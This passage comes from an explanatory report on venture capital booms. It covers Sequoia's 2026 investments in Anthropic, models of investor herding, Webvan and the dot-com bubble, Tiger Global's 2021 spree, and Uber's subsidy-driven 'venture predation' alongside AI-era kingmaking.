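| March 2025 | $61.5bn | about $1bn at the start of the year | up to 60 |
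| February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | over $47bn | under 21 |
| November 2026 listing | $1.5tn, fully diluted | about $81bn in October | 19 |

Sequoia paid less per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in May than in February, and less in February than investors had paid a year earlier. Buyers normally pay a lower multiple for a larger company because they expect slower growth, so the $965 billion valuation was not necessarily a bargain. But Sequoia's second purchase was about five times the first, after revenue had more than tripled, which is how a firm that was learning would behave.

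The timing of the first purchase is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Grady told Boston College's investment committee that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had already arrived. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Sequoia dates this to November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model and its coding tool Claude Code showed that AI agents could do long, complex work on their own. Sequoia replaced Botha in the same month, so the dates alone don't show whether new evidence, new leaders or both led to the purchase. Grady was also speaking ten months later, when the investment had already gained value.

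Anthropic's revenue also depends partly on the investment boom. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025), an analysis for PitchBook, describes a "somewhat circular economy" among chipmakers, AI labs and large cloud companies. Start-ups that raise money to build products on Claude spend some of that money on using it.

### How copying can lead a crowd astray

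Two 1992 papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors decide one at a time whether to buy at a fixed price that is fair at those odds. Each has a private signal, such as its own research, that is right 70% of the time. Investors can see earlier investors' decisions but not their signals, and an investor whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

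The first investor follows its signal. If it buys, the second investor knows that the first signal was good. A second good signal leads to another purchase, while a bad one cancels out the first and leads to a coin toss. The chances that both buy are therefore

Good company: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

Bad company: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

A third investor now sees two purchases but receives a bad signal. For this investor, the chance that the company is good is

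(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57

With a 57% chance that the company is good, the third investor buys despite its own bad signal. It would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth investor learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth faces the same choice and buys too, as does everyone after it. A hundred purchases therefore provide no more information than the first two. If the company is bad, the first two investors both buy about 20% of the time, and the rest follow. Eleven investors who shared their signals and went with the majority would back a bad company only about 8% of the time.

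Following the crowd matters for oversight as well as returns. If each new investor assumes that earlier ones checked a lab's accounts, customers and safety practices, very few of the lab's backers may have checked these themselves.

Sequoia's history does not fit the basic model well. Spark led an Anthropic round in 2023 and Notable joined another in March 2025, yet Sequoia kept declining to invest, perhaps partly because the price kept rising.

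Suppose a share is worth $100 if the company is good and nothing if it is bad, so the original price is $50. After two purchases, the chance that the company is good is 75%, and a seller who understands this will ask $75. The third investor values the share at $57 with a bad signal and $88 with a good one. It now buys only if its signal is good, so its decision again reveals its signal to others. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky made this argument in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998). They also found that herding can return when traders are unsure about several things at once, such as how well informed the others are.

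Prices in private rounds correct mistakes less well than this. Investors in the same round usually pay the same price, and those who join late can often see who is leading. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reports that GIC and Coatue led the February round, five other firms co-led it, and Sequoia was an ordinary participant. The fixed-price model is a reasonable approximation within that round. Skeptics also have no easy way to bet against a private company, so the price mostly reflects the views of investors who want to buy.

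Copying other investors is a weaker explanation for Sequoia's investment in May. Sequoia was one of four lead investors in that round, and leads usually negotiate the terms and do much of the due diligence.

### The cost of missing a winner alone

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that managers may copy others even when their own information favors a different choice. They assume that skilled managers tend to see the same evidence while unskilled ones see only noise, so an observer who sees two managers make the same choice will think better of both.

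Suppose half of all venture firms are skilled. The skilled firms all receive the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and the others decide by coin toss. After learning how the company turned out, LPs compare a firm with one competitor. The table shows how likely they should then think it is that the firm is skilled.

| Firm's choice and the result | Competitor made the same choice | Competitor made the opposite choice |
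|---|---|---|
| Bought, company succeeded | 64% | 47% |
| Bought, company failed | 53% | 20% |
| Declined, company succeeded | 53% | 20% |
| Declined, company failed | 64% | 47% |

If the competitor has already bought, a firm that also buys ends up with a reputation of 64% or 53%. A firm that declines ends up with 20% if the company succeeds and 47% if it fails. Buying is therefore better for a firm's reputation in either case, whatever its own signal was.

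These figures apply if LPs treat every purchase as an honest opinion. If LPs knew that the second firm always copied, they would learn nothing from its purchase and their estimate would stay at 50%, which is still better than either result of declining.

The model is less convincing when investments succeed. In the table, a firm that finds a winner alone looks worse than one that fails alongside others, but venture investors build their reputations on finding winners early. The model also leaves out price.

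Some of Sequoia's behaviour fits the reputation story. Its first purchase was less than 2% of the February round and gave the firm a stake in another leading lab. Lin and Grady also raised $10 billion for later-stage funds in 2026, their first fundraising since taking charge, and LPs would probably have asked why the firm had missed Anthropic. The Information describes a similar reversal with Etched, a start-up that designs AI chips. Sequoia did not invest in Etched's first round in 2023, but when the company raised its Series C, Grady and other partners flew with one of the founders, and Lin took a group to look at its chip designs.

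But a firm that had honestly concluded it was wrong about AI would do the same things. It would also want stakes in several labs if it expected more than one to succeed.

### When a company needs a crowd

Other investors' plans can matter even to a firm that puts no weight on their opinions. In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf study start-ups that need several rounds of funding. These start-ups face financing risk, the chance that later investors will refuse to fund them even though they are still good projects.

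Suppose a firm can pay $100 million for a stake that has an even chance of being worth $300 million if others fund the next round, and is otherwise worthless. If that funding is certain, the stake is worth $150 million on average. If the chance of funding is 90%, the stake is worth $135 million, but at 60% it is worth only $90 million and the firm should decline, even though the company's technology is the same. If every investor expects the others to stay away, none invests, the company runs out of money, and their pessimism appears justified.

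A larger first round reduces this danger, but it also makes it harder for investors to stop funding a company after bad news. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that the option to stop is most valuable for the most innovative projects. Companies with such projects therefore depend heavily on investors' confidence that others will keep funding them.

Frontier labs also depend on this confidence because their computing bills are huge. An investor in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February had good reason to care who else was investing, since rich and committed backers made the next round more likely. Waiting for a crowd to form can therefore be sensible even when the crowd has no special insight. But several labs depend on the same backers, who could all lose confidence at once.

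### Signs of momentum

Investors put $267.2 billion into US start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Mayfield's *Q1 2026 VC Outlook* (2026). That is more than the yearly total Botha had used in his warning. AI companies received 89% of it, up from about 65% in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised $172.6 billion. Other AI companies received 68% of the remaining money, a larger share than all AI companies, including those three, received in 2025.

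These shares overstate how much venture firms agree, because technology companies supplied much of the money in the largest rounds. AI's share of early-stage deals is a better sign of broad enthusiasm, and it was 46.5% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Stanford.

Companies are also raising money faster. Garfinkle cites PitchBook figures that start-ups now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time and with 74% more capital, which implies that they take in money almost nine times as fast. Anthropic's last three private rounds were about five months and then three and a half months apart, which gave investors little time to see how the company had used the previous round's money.

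Valuations can move even faster at young companies. Beliūnas reports that valuations in seven recent Sequoia deals rose about 31-fold on average within a month. One extreme case could account for much of that average, and some of the seven were two-price deals like Starcloud's. In such deals, other investors follow Sequoia.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in a seed round in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. Its investors had no sales to judge, so they had to rely much more on the founders' records and possibly on one another's interest.

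Stanford thinks the venture market is probably in an AI bubble and that envy and fear of missing out drive much of the investment. Investors tend to describe the same events as an opportunity. Will Griffith, a partner at Iconiq, told Reuters that AI businesses have larger markets open to them than investors have ever seen. The venture firm Mayfield calls this a golden era for start-ups. A firm can believe in the opportunity and still overpay for fear of being left out.

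Independent judgments may also be getting rarer. Six funds took 76% of the money US venture firms raised in the first quarter of 2026, and Stanford warns that ideas are consolidating around fewer decision-makers.

### Telling a herd from informed investors

Data on funding rounds cannot distinguish herding from many investors acting on the same good information. Firms that had all studied the same revenue figures would buy at about the same time and push up the price, just as copying firms would. Anthropic's success doesn't rule out herding either, because even in the copying model, a company that the first two investors buy is good three times out of four.

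Researchers would need to know what each firm thought of a company before it learned who else was investing. They could then check whether firms with a poor opinion of the company invested anyway once a respected lead had joined. They could also compare investors who committed to a round before its leads were known with those who committed afterwards. If the later group knew less about the company and would not have invested without those leads, copying or reputation would be the more likely explanation, though financing risk could produce the same result.

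Learning explains Sequoia's May investment best. The firm took a leading role and sharply increased its stake after seeing Anthropic's revenue more than triple in about three months. The February purchase is more ambiguous, because it was smaller, GIC and Coatue led the round, and Sequoia's new leaders had just taken over. Bessemer's partners wrote down their worries about Anthropic before deciding whether to invest in 2024. A similar memo from Sequoia, dated before GIC and Coatue agreed to lead, would be much better evidence than the dates and prices.

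## The internet boom of 1999–2000 and Tiger Global in 2021

Sequoia was one of the main backers of Webvan, an online grocer that opened in June 1999 and went bankrupt two years later. Webvan grew during the internet boom, when investors promised venture funds more money in two years than in the previous half-century. Another boom peaked in 2021. Its busiest investor was Tiger Global, a New York hedge fund firm that also buys shares in private companies.

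### The money raised in 1999 and 2000

LPs committed $62.8 billion to US venture funds in 1999, more than twice as much as in 1998, and $105.8 billion in 2000, according to the National Science Board's *Industry, Technology, and the Global Marketplace*. Venture funds invested the money almost as fast as they raised it, putting $106.3 billion into companies in 2000, five times as much as in 1998. More than 40% of that year's investment went to internet companies.

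Recent returns explain much of the rush. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2020), based on the accounts of almost 2,000 US venture funds, shows a gain of 84% in the last quarter of 1999 and 240% in the year to June 2000. LPs competed to get into the best-known funds, and Cambridge Associates' *Aftermath of the Venture Capital Bubble* (2002) describes them as willing to pay management fees of 2.5% and carry of 25% or even 30%.

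Technology shares peaked in March 2000, but the recorded value of venture funds rose another 3.6% in the second quarter and 10.7% in the third before falling. The funds' yearly returns from June 2000 to June 2003 compound to a loss of about 65%.

### Webvan

Louis Borders, who had co-founded the Borders bookstore chain, started Webvan to replace supermarkets with automated warehouses. Carousels would bring the goods to workers, and Webvan's executives expected each worker to be ten times as productive as someone walking the aisles. Benchmark, Sequoia, SoftBank and others gave Webvan more than $120 million before it opened, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. The first warehouse, in Oakland, could handle as much food as about 20 supermarkets.

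Webvan began deliveries on June 2, 1999. Five weeks later, it hired the engineering company Bechtel to build more warehouses across the country, at an expected cost of over $1 billion (Bechtel, 1999). The plan covered 26 markets in two years (CNNfn, *Webvan in $1B expansion*, 1999). Borders had predicted that Oakland would make a profit within six to twelve months, so Webvan placed the order long before it could know whether he was right. In October 2000, Springer (2000) reported in Supermarket News that Oakland had missed its profit target.

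Amazon had bought a stake in HomeGrocer, Webvan's rival in Seattle, and Webvan's executives thought they had to dominate the market first. Investors also expected speed. David Beirne, the Benchmark partner on Webvan's board, later told The New York Times that "in order to raise the money, we had to promise investors rapid growth."

Webvan went public in November 1999, five months after it opened. It was worth $7.9 billion at the end of its first day of trading, compared with $18.3 billion for Kroger, the largest US supermarket operator, according to The Seattle Times (2001). In 2000, Webvan lost $453 million on sales of $178 million, or about $2.50 for every dollar of groceries it sold. Its first-day value was 44 times those sales. *Webvan's Demise or When Technology Fails to Meet Operations*, a student case study from Harvard, reports that most of the warehouses ran at a third of their capacity,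 that Webvan had not tested the warehouse design before Bechtel started building, and that it later abandoned some of the design's features.

Webvan bought HomeGrocer in September 2000, but the combined company kept losing money. It closed in July 2001 and laid off most of its 2,000 employees with little notice. It had spent more than $1.2 billion in two years, or about $1,600 for each of the 750,000 active customers that GlobeSt (2001) reported it had when it closed. It had $15 million in cash at the end of September, according to Webvan's *Form 8-K* (2001). Borders offered $2.5 million for the software, plus $500,000 of debt.

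The venture firms still held large stakes in Webvan when its share price collapsed after the listing. Webvan's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in April 2001, lists SoftBank with 9.7% of the shares, Sequoia with 8.4% and Benchmark with 7.6%. Sequoia's 40 million shares would have been worth about $1 billion at the first day's closing price and $19 million at the end of 2000. The firms may have sold other shares earlier, but a fund that recorded these at their 1999 price reported a gain it never received.

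The British supermarket chain Tesco tried the same business more slowly. In 1996 it began taking online orders at a single store, where staff picked goods from existing shelves, and it tested and adjusted the service for nearly two years. It charged for delivery from the start. By 2001, analysts expected Tesco's online grocery business to earn about $22 million on sales of $420 million. Webvan could not simply have copied Tesco, which already had stores and customers, but it could have run its Oakland warehouse for a year before ordering more if its investors had been willing to wait.

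### What the funds returned

Cambridge Associates compares each vintage with what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The table shows results after fees and carry up to June 2020, by which time the older funds had sold nearly everything.

| Vintage | TVPI | Same money in the S&P 500 | Median fund's IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 5.07 | 1.37 | 40.9% |
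| 1998 | 1.50 | 1.08 | −0.3% |
| 1999 | 0.95 | 1.15 | −3.2% |
| 2000 | 1.05 | 1.49 | −1.3% |
| 2002 | 0.97 | 1.74 | −0.7% |
| 2003 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 2.2% |

LPs in the 1999 funds lost 5% of their money over two decades. Those in the 2000 funds made 5%, compared with the 49% they would have made in the stock market. A fund at the 75th percentile of the 2000 vintage earned only 4.9% a year. Investing with a well-known firm did not guarantee a good result. *Returns for brand-name VC funds* (Primack, 2012) reports figures for boom-era funds run by firms such as Accel, Benchmark and Lightspeed, and notes that the median fund in every vintage from 1998 to 2001 was still below cost.

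The LPs who did best had invested three or four years before the peak, when far less money was going into start-ups. Waiting for the crash did not help much, since the 2002 funds also lost money. But that vintage includes only 31 funds, so a few bad ones could have lowered its returns.

The boom can also distort long-run averages, so the long record a GP quotes depends partly on its start date. Venture capital's 25-year return was 36% a year up to June 2020, when the period still included the late 1990s. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) reports a return of 9% a year for the 25 years beginning in March 2001, compared with 12.1% for the same money in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index.

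### The firms that gave money back

By 2002, many venture firms had more money than they could sensibly invest. Charles River Ventures released its LPs from $750 million of the $1.2 billion they had promised to one fund, then the largest such cut, according to Buyouts' *CRV Slashes Fund By $750 Million*. It also agreed to give up about $165 million in fees, which is 22% of the money released and so probably includes fees for future years. Accel cut a $1.6 billion fund by about a third. Mohr Davidow reduced an $848 million fund to $450 million in two steps (Buyouts' *Second Cut By MDV Could Signal More Fund Reductions In 03*). Kleiner Perkins told its LPs it planned to shrink a $1 billion fund to $800 million (Buyouts' *VC Downsizing Hits Kleiner Perkins*).

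These firms gave up income, which supports the view that reputation restrains GPs, but they also acted under pressure. When Redpoint made its first cut, an unnamed LP still complained to Buyouts that the firm seemed to want to "suck the fund dry on management fees" (*Redpoint Cuts, CRV Considers Trimming Fat*), and Redpoint later cut the fund again.

Most firms kept the money they had not invested. In 2002, 26 funds gave back $5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture Fund-Raising Hits 21-Year Low*. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, estimated that funds still held about $80 billion of uninvested commitments that September. The refunds equaled roughly 6% of that amount.

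### Tiger Global

Before 2021, Tiger had never made more than 30 private investments in a quarter. Its quarterly record later reached 133, according to Fortune (2023). According to CB Insights figures in PE Insights, it backed 79 deals in 2020 and 335 in 2021, or about 1.3 per working day.

Tiger could move this fast partly because it outsourced some of its research. The Generalist reports that it paid consultancies such as Bain to help find and evaluate companies, which let it cover many countries without a large permanent staff. It also did less after investing. Founders told Business Insider, in *How Tiger Global threw out the venture-capital rulebook*, that Tiger rarely took board seats and that they liked its speed and hands-off approach. A founder with several offers may well prefer an investor who decides in days, pays more and asks for less control.

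Tiger's speed also put pressure on its competitors. Fortune (2021) described its terms as hard to compete with. A firm that wanted six weeks to examine a company could lose the deal to one that needed a few days, so even careful investors had a reason to do less research.

In 2022 Tiger closed a $12.7 billion fund, almost twice the size of the $6.65 billion fund it had closed a year earlier. Employees put in more than $1.5 billion, or about 12% of the fund, while managers typically put in 1% or 2%. Tiger was not a careful investor in 2021, which suggests that having their own money at risk is not enough to make managers cautious.

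Valuations fell soon afterwards. In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Tiger had marked down its private holdings by about a third during 2022, a paper loss of about $23 billion. Tiger originally hoped to raise $6 billion for its next main fund, which closed in 2024 at $2.2 billion, less than a fifth of what LPs had given it two years before. They reacted faster than LPs did to most of the poor performers of 2000, perhaps because the write-downs came just as Tiger was asking for more money.

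The final result isn't known yet, because a fund from 2022 can hold its companies into the 2030s and some may recover. Across the wider market, US venture funds returned 7.4% a year in the five years to March 2026, according to Cambridge Associates, while the same money in the Nasdaq would have earned 11.6%. Stanford writes that the recorded value of venture funds nearly doubled in 2021, that LPs committed record amounts through 2022 because of those values, and that many companies have since sold at a discount.

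### Research on hot markets

*Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), by Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, used more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995 to measure how much inflows into venture funds raise start-up valuations. After controlling for each company's age, stage, industry and location and for the level of the stock market, it found that valuations rose by between 7% and 21% when inflows doubled. The companies funded at higher prices were no more likely to succeed, which suggests that investors were competing for a limited number of good start-ups.

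Commitments grew more than tenfold between 1995 and 2000, or a little over three doublings. On these estimates, the extra money alone would have raised prices by 25% to 90%. The true effect may have been different, because the study's data end before the boom and include no period like 1999.

Higher prices do not prove that investors chose worse companies. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared US start-ups that first received venture money in busy and quiet periods between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in busy periods were more likely to fail and less likely to list on the stock market. But the ones that did list were worth more on their first day and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The most experienced venture firms showed the same pattern, so inexperienced investors cannot be the whole explanation.

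Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also examined whether money causes this shift or follows good ideas. They looked at changes in venture investment linked to earlier fundraising by buyout funds, which depends on how much LPs want to put into private funds in general and has little to do with new technology. The pattern held for these changes, and they concluded that plentiful money makes it easier to try a risky idea because a start-up that shows promise can expect to find more funding later.

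The two studies are consistent with each other. Suppose that in a quiet market, a start-up costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of being worth $100 million. On average it is worth $20 million, twice its price. In a hot market, investors choose a bolder start-up with a 12% chance of being worth $170 million, or $20.4 million on average. At $10 million, it would be a slightly better investment than the first. But if competition has pushed the price to $20 million, investors barely get their money back on average, even though the start-up is just as valuable to everyone else as it would be at the lower price.

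### Whether booms are worth their cost

The economist Carlota Perez defended booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), arguing that investors repeatedly overspend on a new technology and lose heavily, but leave behind infrastructure that later businesses use for decades. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) applies the idea to Britain's railway mania and the telecoms boom of the 1990s, both of which built lasting networks and ruined their investors.

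Webvan left little that anyone could use, as the offer for its software shows, but it did leave people with experience. Mick Mountz, a former employee, later founded the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012. Defenders of booms can reasonably count this as a benefit, although $1.2 billion is a high price for it, and Tesco learned how to sell groceries online for much less.

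Critics reply that investors in a boom also fund the same experiment several times. In November 1999, HomeGrocer was planning to expand into 20 new locations, and Webvan announced a warehouse near Seattle, HomeGrocer's home city. The two companies merged less than a year later.

Another complaint is that fashionable companies take money from useful ones. Medical and health companies received nearly 21% of US venture money in 1992 and 4% in 2000. But the amount they received grew. Their 4% in 2000 was about $4.3 billion, more than venture funds had invested in all industries combined in 1994.

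The damage to other companies is easier to see after the crash. The National Science Board found that funds moved toward safer, later-stage companies in 2001 and 2002, and that seed and start-up financing suffered most. A boom pays for many risky experiments at once, but the bust makes the next ones harder to fund. Neither study of hot markets can show whether steadier funding would have produced more useful inventions over the whole cycle.

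The people who benefit are also not always the ones who paid. Pension funds supplied about 44% of the money committed to US venture funds between 1990 and 2002. An Amazon customer gains from better warehouses, while a teachers' pension fund that earned the average return on the 1999 vintage lost 5% of the money it put in.

### Diligence and product care

Beirne had sat on Webvan's board since October 1997, almost two years before the first delivery, and Michael Moritz of Sequoia had also been a director. They could have asked for a proper trial of the Oakland warehouse before Webvan ordered more. But a board seat does not give an investor a reason to slow a company down when the next round of funding depends on growth.

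Webvan's mistake was to expand an untested business. There is no sign that it treated customers carelessly or sold them unsafe food, and the losses fell mainly on its shareholders and employees. The case is therefore good evidence that investors' demand for growth can lead a company to expand before testing its business, but it gives little reason to think that such demand makes products dangerous.

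Tiger had the opposite problem, since it gave up much of the oversight that board seats provide. Its write-downs don't prove that its research was bad, because slower investors' holdings also fell in 2022. A fair test would compare the failure rate of its companies with that of companies other firms backed at the same stage and in the same months.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose many investors included Tiger, is the clearest case from 2021 of harm to customers. It collapsed in November 2022 owing them billions of dollars, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Speed alone can't explain why investors missed the fraud, because Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said it had spent about eight months on due diligence. Sequoia, which had a long record of choosing companies, also lost its money. Longer due diligence may not uncover deliberate fraud,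 but an independent board with access to the accounts would have had a better chance, and FTX's investors had not insisted on one.

### Comparison with AI investing in 2026

US venture investment reached $320 billion in 2025, the second-highest total ever, according to NVCA (2026), and investors put in almost as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

| | 1999–2000 | 2021 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
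| Revenue | Small at many companies; Webvan sold $178m in 2000 | Real but expensive; Airtable's price was 75 times its revenue | Large at the leading labs; almost $17bn at Anthropic in the third quarter |
| Concentration | One industry, many companies | Many industries and companies | Three labs took 65% of US venture money in the first quarter |
| Source of money | LPs, especially pension funds | LPs and hedge fund firms such as Tiger | Technology companies, sovereign funds and venture firms |
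| Debt | Little at Webvan, heavy in telecoms | Minor role in most start-ups | $326bn borrowed by five technology companies this year |
| Exits | Stock market open to very young companies | Record $862bn | A few giant listings, little for the rest |

Anthropic loses far less relative to its revenue than Webvan did. Global Rift, which compiles figures from company filings and news reports, puts Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 at $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. The much larger net loss that Anthropic reported was mostly an accounting charge that grew with its valuation. OpenAI falls between the two, having used $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter on revenue of $5.7 billion, or 65 cents per dollar. Webvan is a better comparison for a start-up that raises billions before it has a product.

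Webvan's warehouse order is a closer parallel to Anthropic's computing commitments. The order meant spending about $500 million a year, almost three times Webvan's sales in 2000. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over about a decade, roughly 80% of which the company can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $52 billion a year, which Anthropic's current revenue would cover. But a later estimate by the investment site The Motley Fool put the total at $895 billion, with about half due by 2030. Anthropic would have to keep growing to afford those payments, which would average more than $100 billion a year.

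The telecoms boom is the closest precedent for the debt used to fund AI investment. PIMCO, a large bond investor, expects the biggest cloud companies to put about 94% of their operating cash flow into capital spending in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. These companies have profitable older businesses, which many telecoms builders lacked, so they can survive a larger mistake. But their new assets may be less durable. Buildings and power lines last for decades, as railways did, but owners typically expect to replace AI chips within about six years.

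The AI boom is more concentrated than either earlier boom. LPs in 2000 could lose money on hundreds of separate companies, whereas many start-ups today build their products on the same few labs' models. In Stanford's view, the main danger is therefore losses across the whole market if the labs' technology disappoints, more than the loss of money invested in the labs themselves.

The comparison with 2021 holds best for exits. Smaller AI companies have high recorded valuations, but their investors have few ways to sell their stakes for cash, as was true of start-ups after Tiger's boom. Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Garfinkle that if Anthropic's shares performed well, it would encourage more deals and exits, while a weak performance would raise doubts about AI valuations in general.

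Private investors may also be slow to react if public investors change their minds, as they were in 2000, when venture funds went on reporting gains for two quarters after the crash had begun. In one week of October 2026, venture firms kept making large investments in AI companies while worries about data center spending pushed down shares in SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026), though one bad week is not a crash.

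## Capital as a weapon, from Uber to AI software

Webvan lost money because its warehouses cost too much to run, but Uber's losses were partly deliberate. It charged less for rides than they cost to provide so that it could outgrow its rivals. Its operating losses from 2014 to 2018 came to about $12 billion, based on figures in *Venture Predation* (2023), a paper by the law professors Wansley and Weinstein. *Venture Predation* argues that early investors can profit from such losses even if the company never recovers them.

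### Uber's subsidy war

Uber began as a website for ordering black cars in San Francisco, at about one and a half times the price of a taxi, and later added an app. Two start-ups, Sidecar and Lyft, then let drivers use their own cars. Uber asked the city's regulators to shut them down and copied the idea when the regulators did nothing. By the time it went public in May 2019, Uber had raised about $24 billion from private investors. Fortune (2019) put the total at $20 billion, including debt.

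Uber subsidised both sides of each trip, with bonuses for drivers and cheap or free rides for passengers. In 2014 it advertised fares 50% below taxi fares. Taxi companies couldn't match them, because regulators in most cities fixed their fares. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020.

Lyft was harder to beat because it had venture money too. Uber employees set up fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft paid nearby drivers, so Uber could outbid it. In early 2015 Uber had more than 90% of the US ride-hailing market. Its share fell after a series of scandals and a fatal self-driving crash, and by 2023 it had about three quarters of the market and Lyft had the rest.

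In 2018 Uber lost $3 billion on revenue of $11.3 billion, or 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Fare subsidies accounted for only part of its losses. It also spent more than $2.5 billion over several years on self-driving cars and was building a food delivery business. In the last quarter of 2019, Uber reported a $742 million profit on rides by an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs, while the company as a whole lost $1.1 billion.

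Wansley and Weinstein compare what early and late investors got from Uber and from WeWork, which rented out shared offices.

| Investor | Investment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in Uber | $9m in 2011 | about $5.8bn |
| Menlo Ventures in Uber | $20m in the next round | 93 times its money, after selling half its shares |
| Buyers at Uber's last private valuation | $76bn valuation | company worth $69.7bn after its first trading day |
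| Benchmark in WeWork | led a $17.5m round in 2012 | $315.5m from share sales, about 15 times its money |
| SoftBank in WeWork | over $20bn in shares and loans | lost most of it |

The founders also sold early. Travis Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of Uber shares before the listing, and WeWork's Adam Neumann took out $700 million through share sales and loans before his company's listing failed.

Investors who bought Uber shares at the $45 listing price and held them did better than the first day of trading suggested. Uber reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2023, and the shares ended that year at about $62. In 2023, Wansley and Weinstein doubted that the profits would last, but Uber reported an operating profit of about $2.8 billion for 2024.

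### Venture predation step by step

In ordinary predatory pricing, a large company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices to recover its losses, a stage economists call recoupment. Venture predation differs in where the money comes from and who needs recoupment.

Venture firms give a start-up enough cash to sell at a loss for years because low prices are a quick way to get the enormous growth that their funds depend on.

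Second, the start-up sells below cost. Private companies don't have to publish accounts, so rivals can't easily tell whether its prices are low because it is more efficient or because its investors are covering the losses. The rivals' backers may conclude that the start-up is more efficient and stop funding them.

Third, the early investors and founders sell their shares to people who expect the company to dominate its market and raise prices. The company doesn't have to be profitable by then, as long as buyers think it could be.

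Suppose a ride costs $10 to provide and a start-up charges $7. After 100 million rides it has lost $300 million, and its weaker rivals have closed. An early fund supplied $10 million of that money and owns 10% of the company. Late investors think the company has a 30% chance of becoming a monopoly worth $4 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so they value it at 0.3 × $4 billion, or $1.2 billion. The early fund can then sell its stake for $120 million, 12 times what it paid.

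If the late investors are right about the odds, they break even on average. But if the true chance is only 5%, the company is worth $200 million, less than it spent on subsidies, and the late investors have paid $120 million for a stake worth $20 million. The early fund keeps its $110 million profit either way.

To recoup the $300 million, the company would have to sell another 150 million rides at $12 each, without a new competitor offering them for $11.

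### Why the law may miss it

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff claiming predatory pricing must prove both that the defendant charged less than an appropriate measure of its costs and that it had a reasonable prospect, or a "dangerous probability", of recouping its losses. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, customers benefit from lower prices. Plaintiffs have found this standard almost impossible to meet.

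A start-up with a 5% chance of becoming a monopoly would probably pass this test, because a court would see little prospect of recoupment. Under the rule, such a strategy is too unprofitable to be a concern. In the example, the strategy was unprofitable for the investors as a group but profitable for the fund that could sell early.

Recoupment affected the outcome of two lawsuits against Uber. In 2021 a federal court in California rejected a claim by Flywheel, a taxi-app company, partly because Flywheel had not shown why Lyft couldn't keep Uber's prices down. A year earlier, another judge had let Sidecar's claim go forward, accepting that network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, might stop a smaller company like Lyft from taking Uber's customers.

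Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to abolish the recoupment requirement. Failing that, they would let a jury infer a likelihood of recoupment from investors' willingness to keep funding the losses. But investors in almost every young company expect losses to turn into profits, often because they expect costs to fall or the product to improve, so a loose version of the rule could punish ordinary introductory offers. Wansley and Weinstein respond that pricing is predatory only when a company aims it at particular rivals and keeps it up for years, though they admit there is no easy way to draw the line.

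### Making a king

Investors can also use capital to shape expectations. In kingmaking, they give one young company so much money that customers, recruits and other investors begin to treat it as the winner. In *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, Calhoun, a venture investor, distinguishes this from funding companies that need a lot of capital, such as frontier AI labs. He thinks investors more often use the money to buy growth and create an "appearance of inevitability".

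Large venture funds are in the best position to do this. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook told Garfinkle that they can "win deals by pricing out the rest of the market". Early rounds for AI companies are already larger than usual, and Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) reports that capital has concentrated in the companies investors see as category leaders.

In late 2025 TechCrunch described kingmaking among start-ups that use AI to automate accounting. DualEntry, Rillet and Campfire sell enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which companies use to keep their books and manage other back-office work. They compete with older products such as Oracle's NetSuite.

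| Company | Raised in 2025 | Lead investors | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualEntry | $90m | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | still active in July 2026, apparently with no new round |
| Rillet | $95m | Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Iconiq | raised $100m at a $1bn valuation in August 2026 |
| Campfire | $100m | Accel, Ribbit Capital | opened a London office and released a tool for switching customers over |

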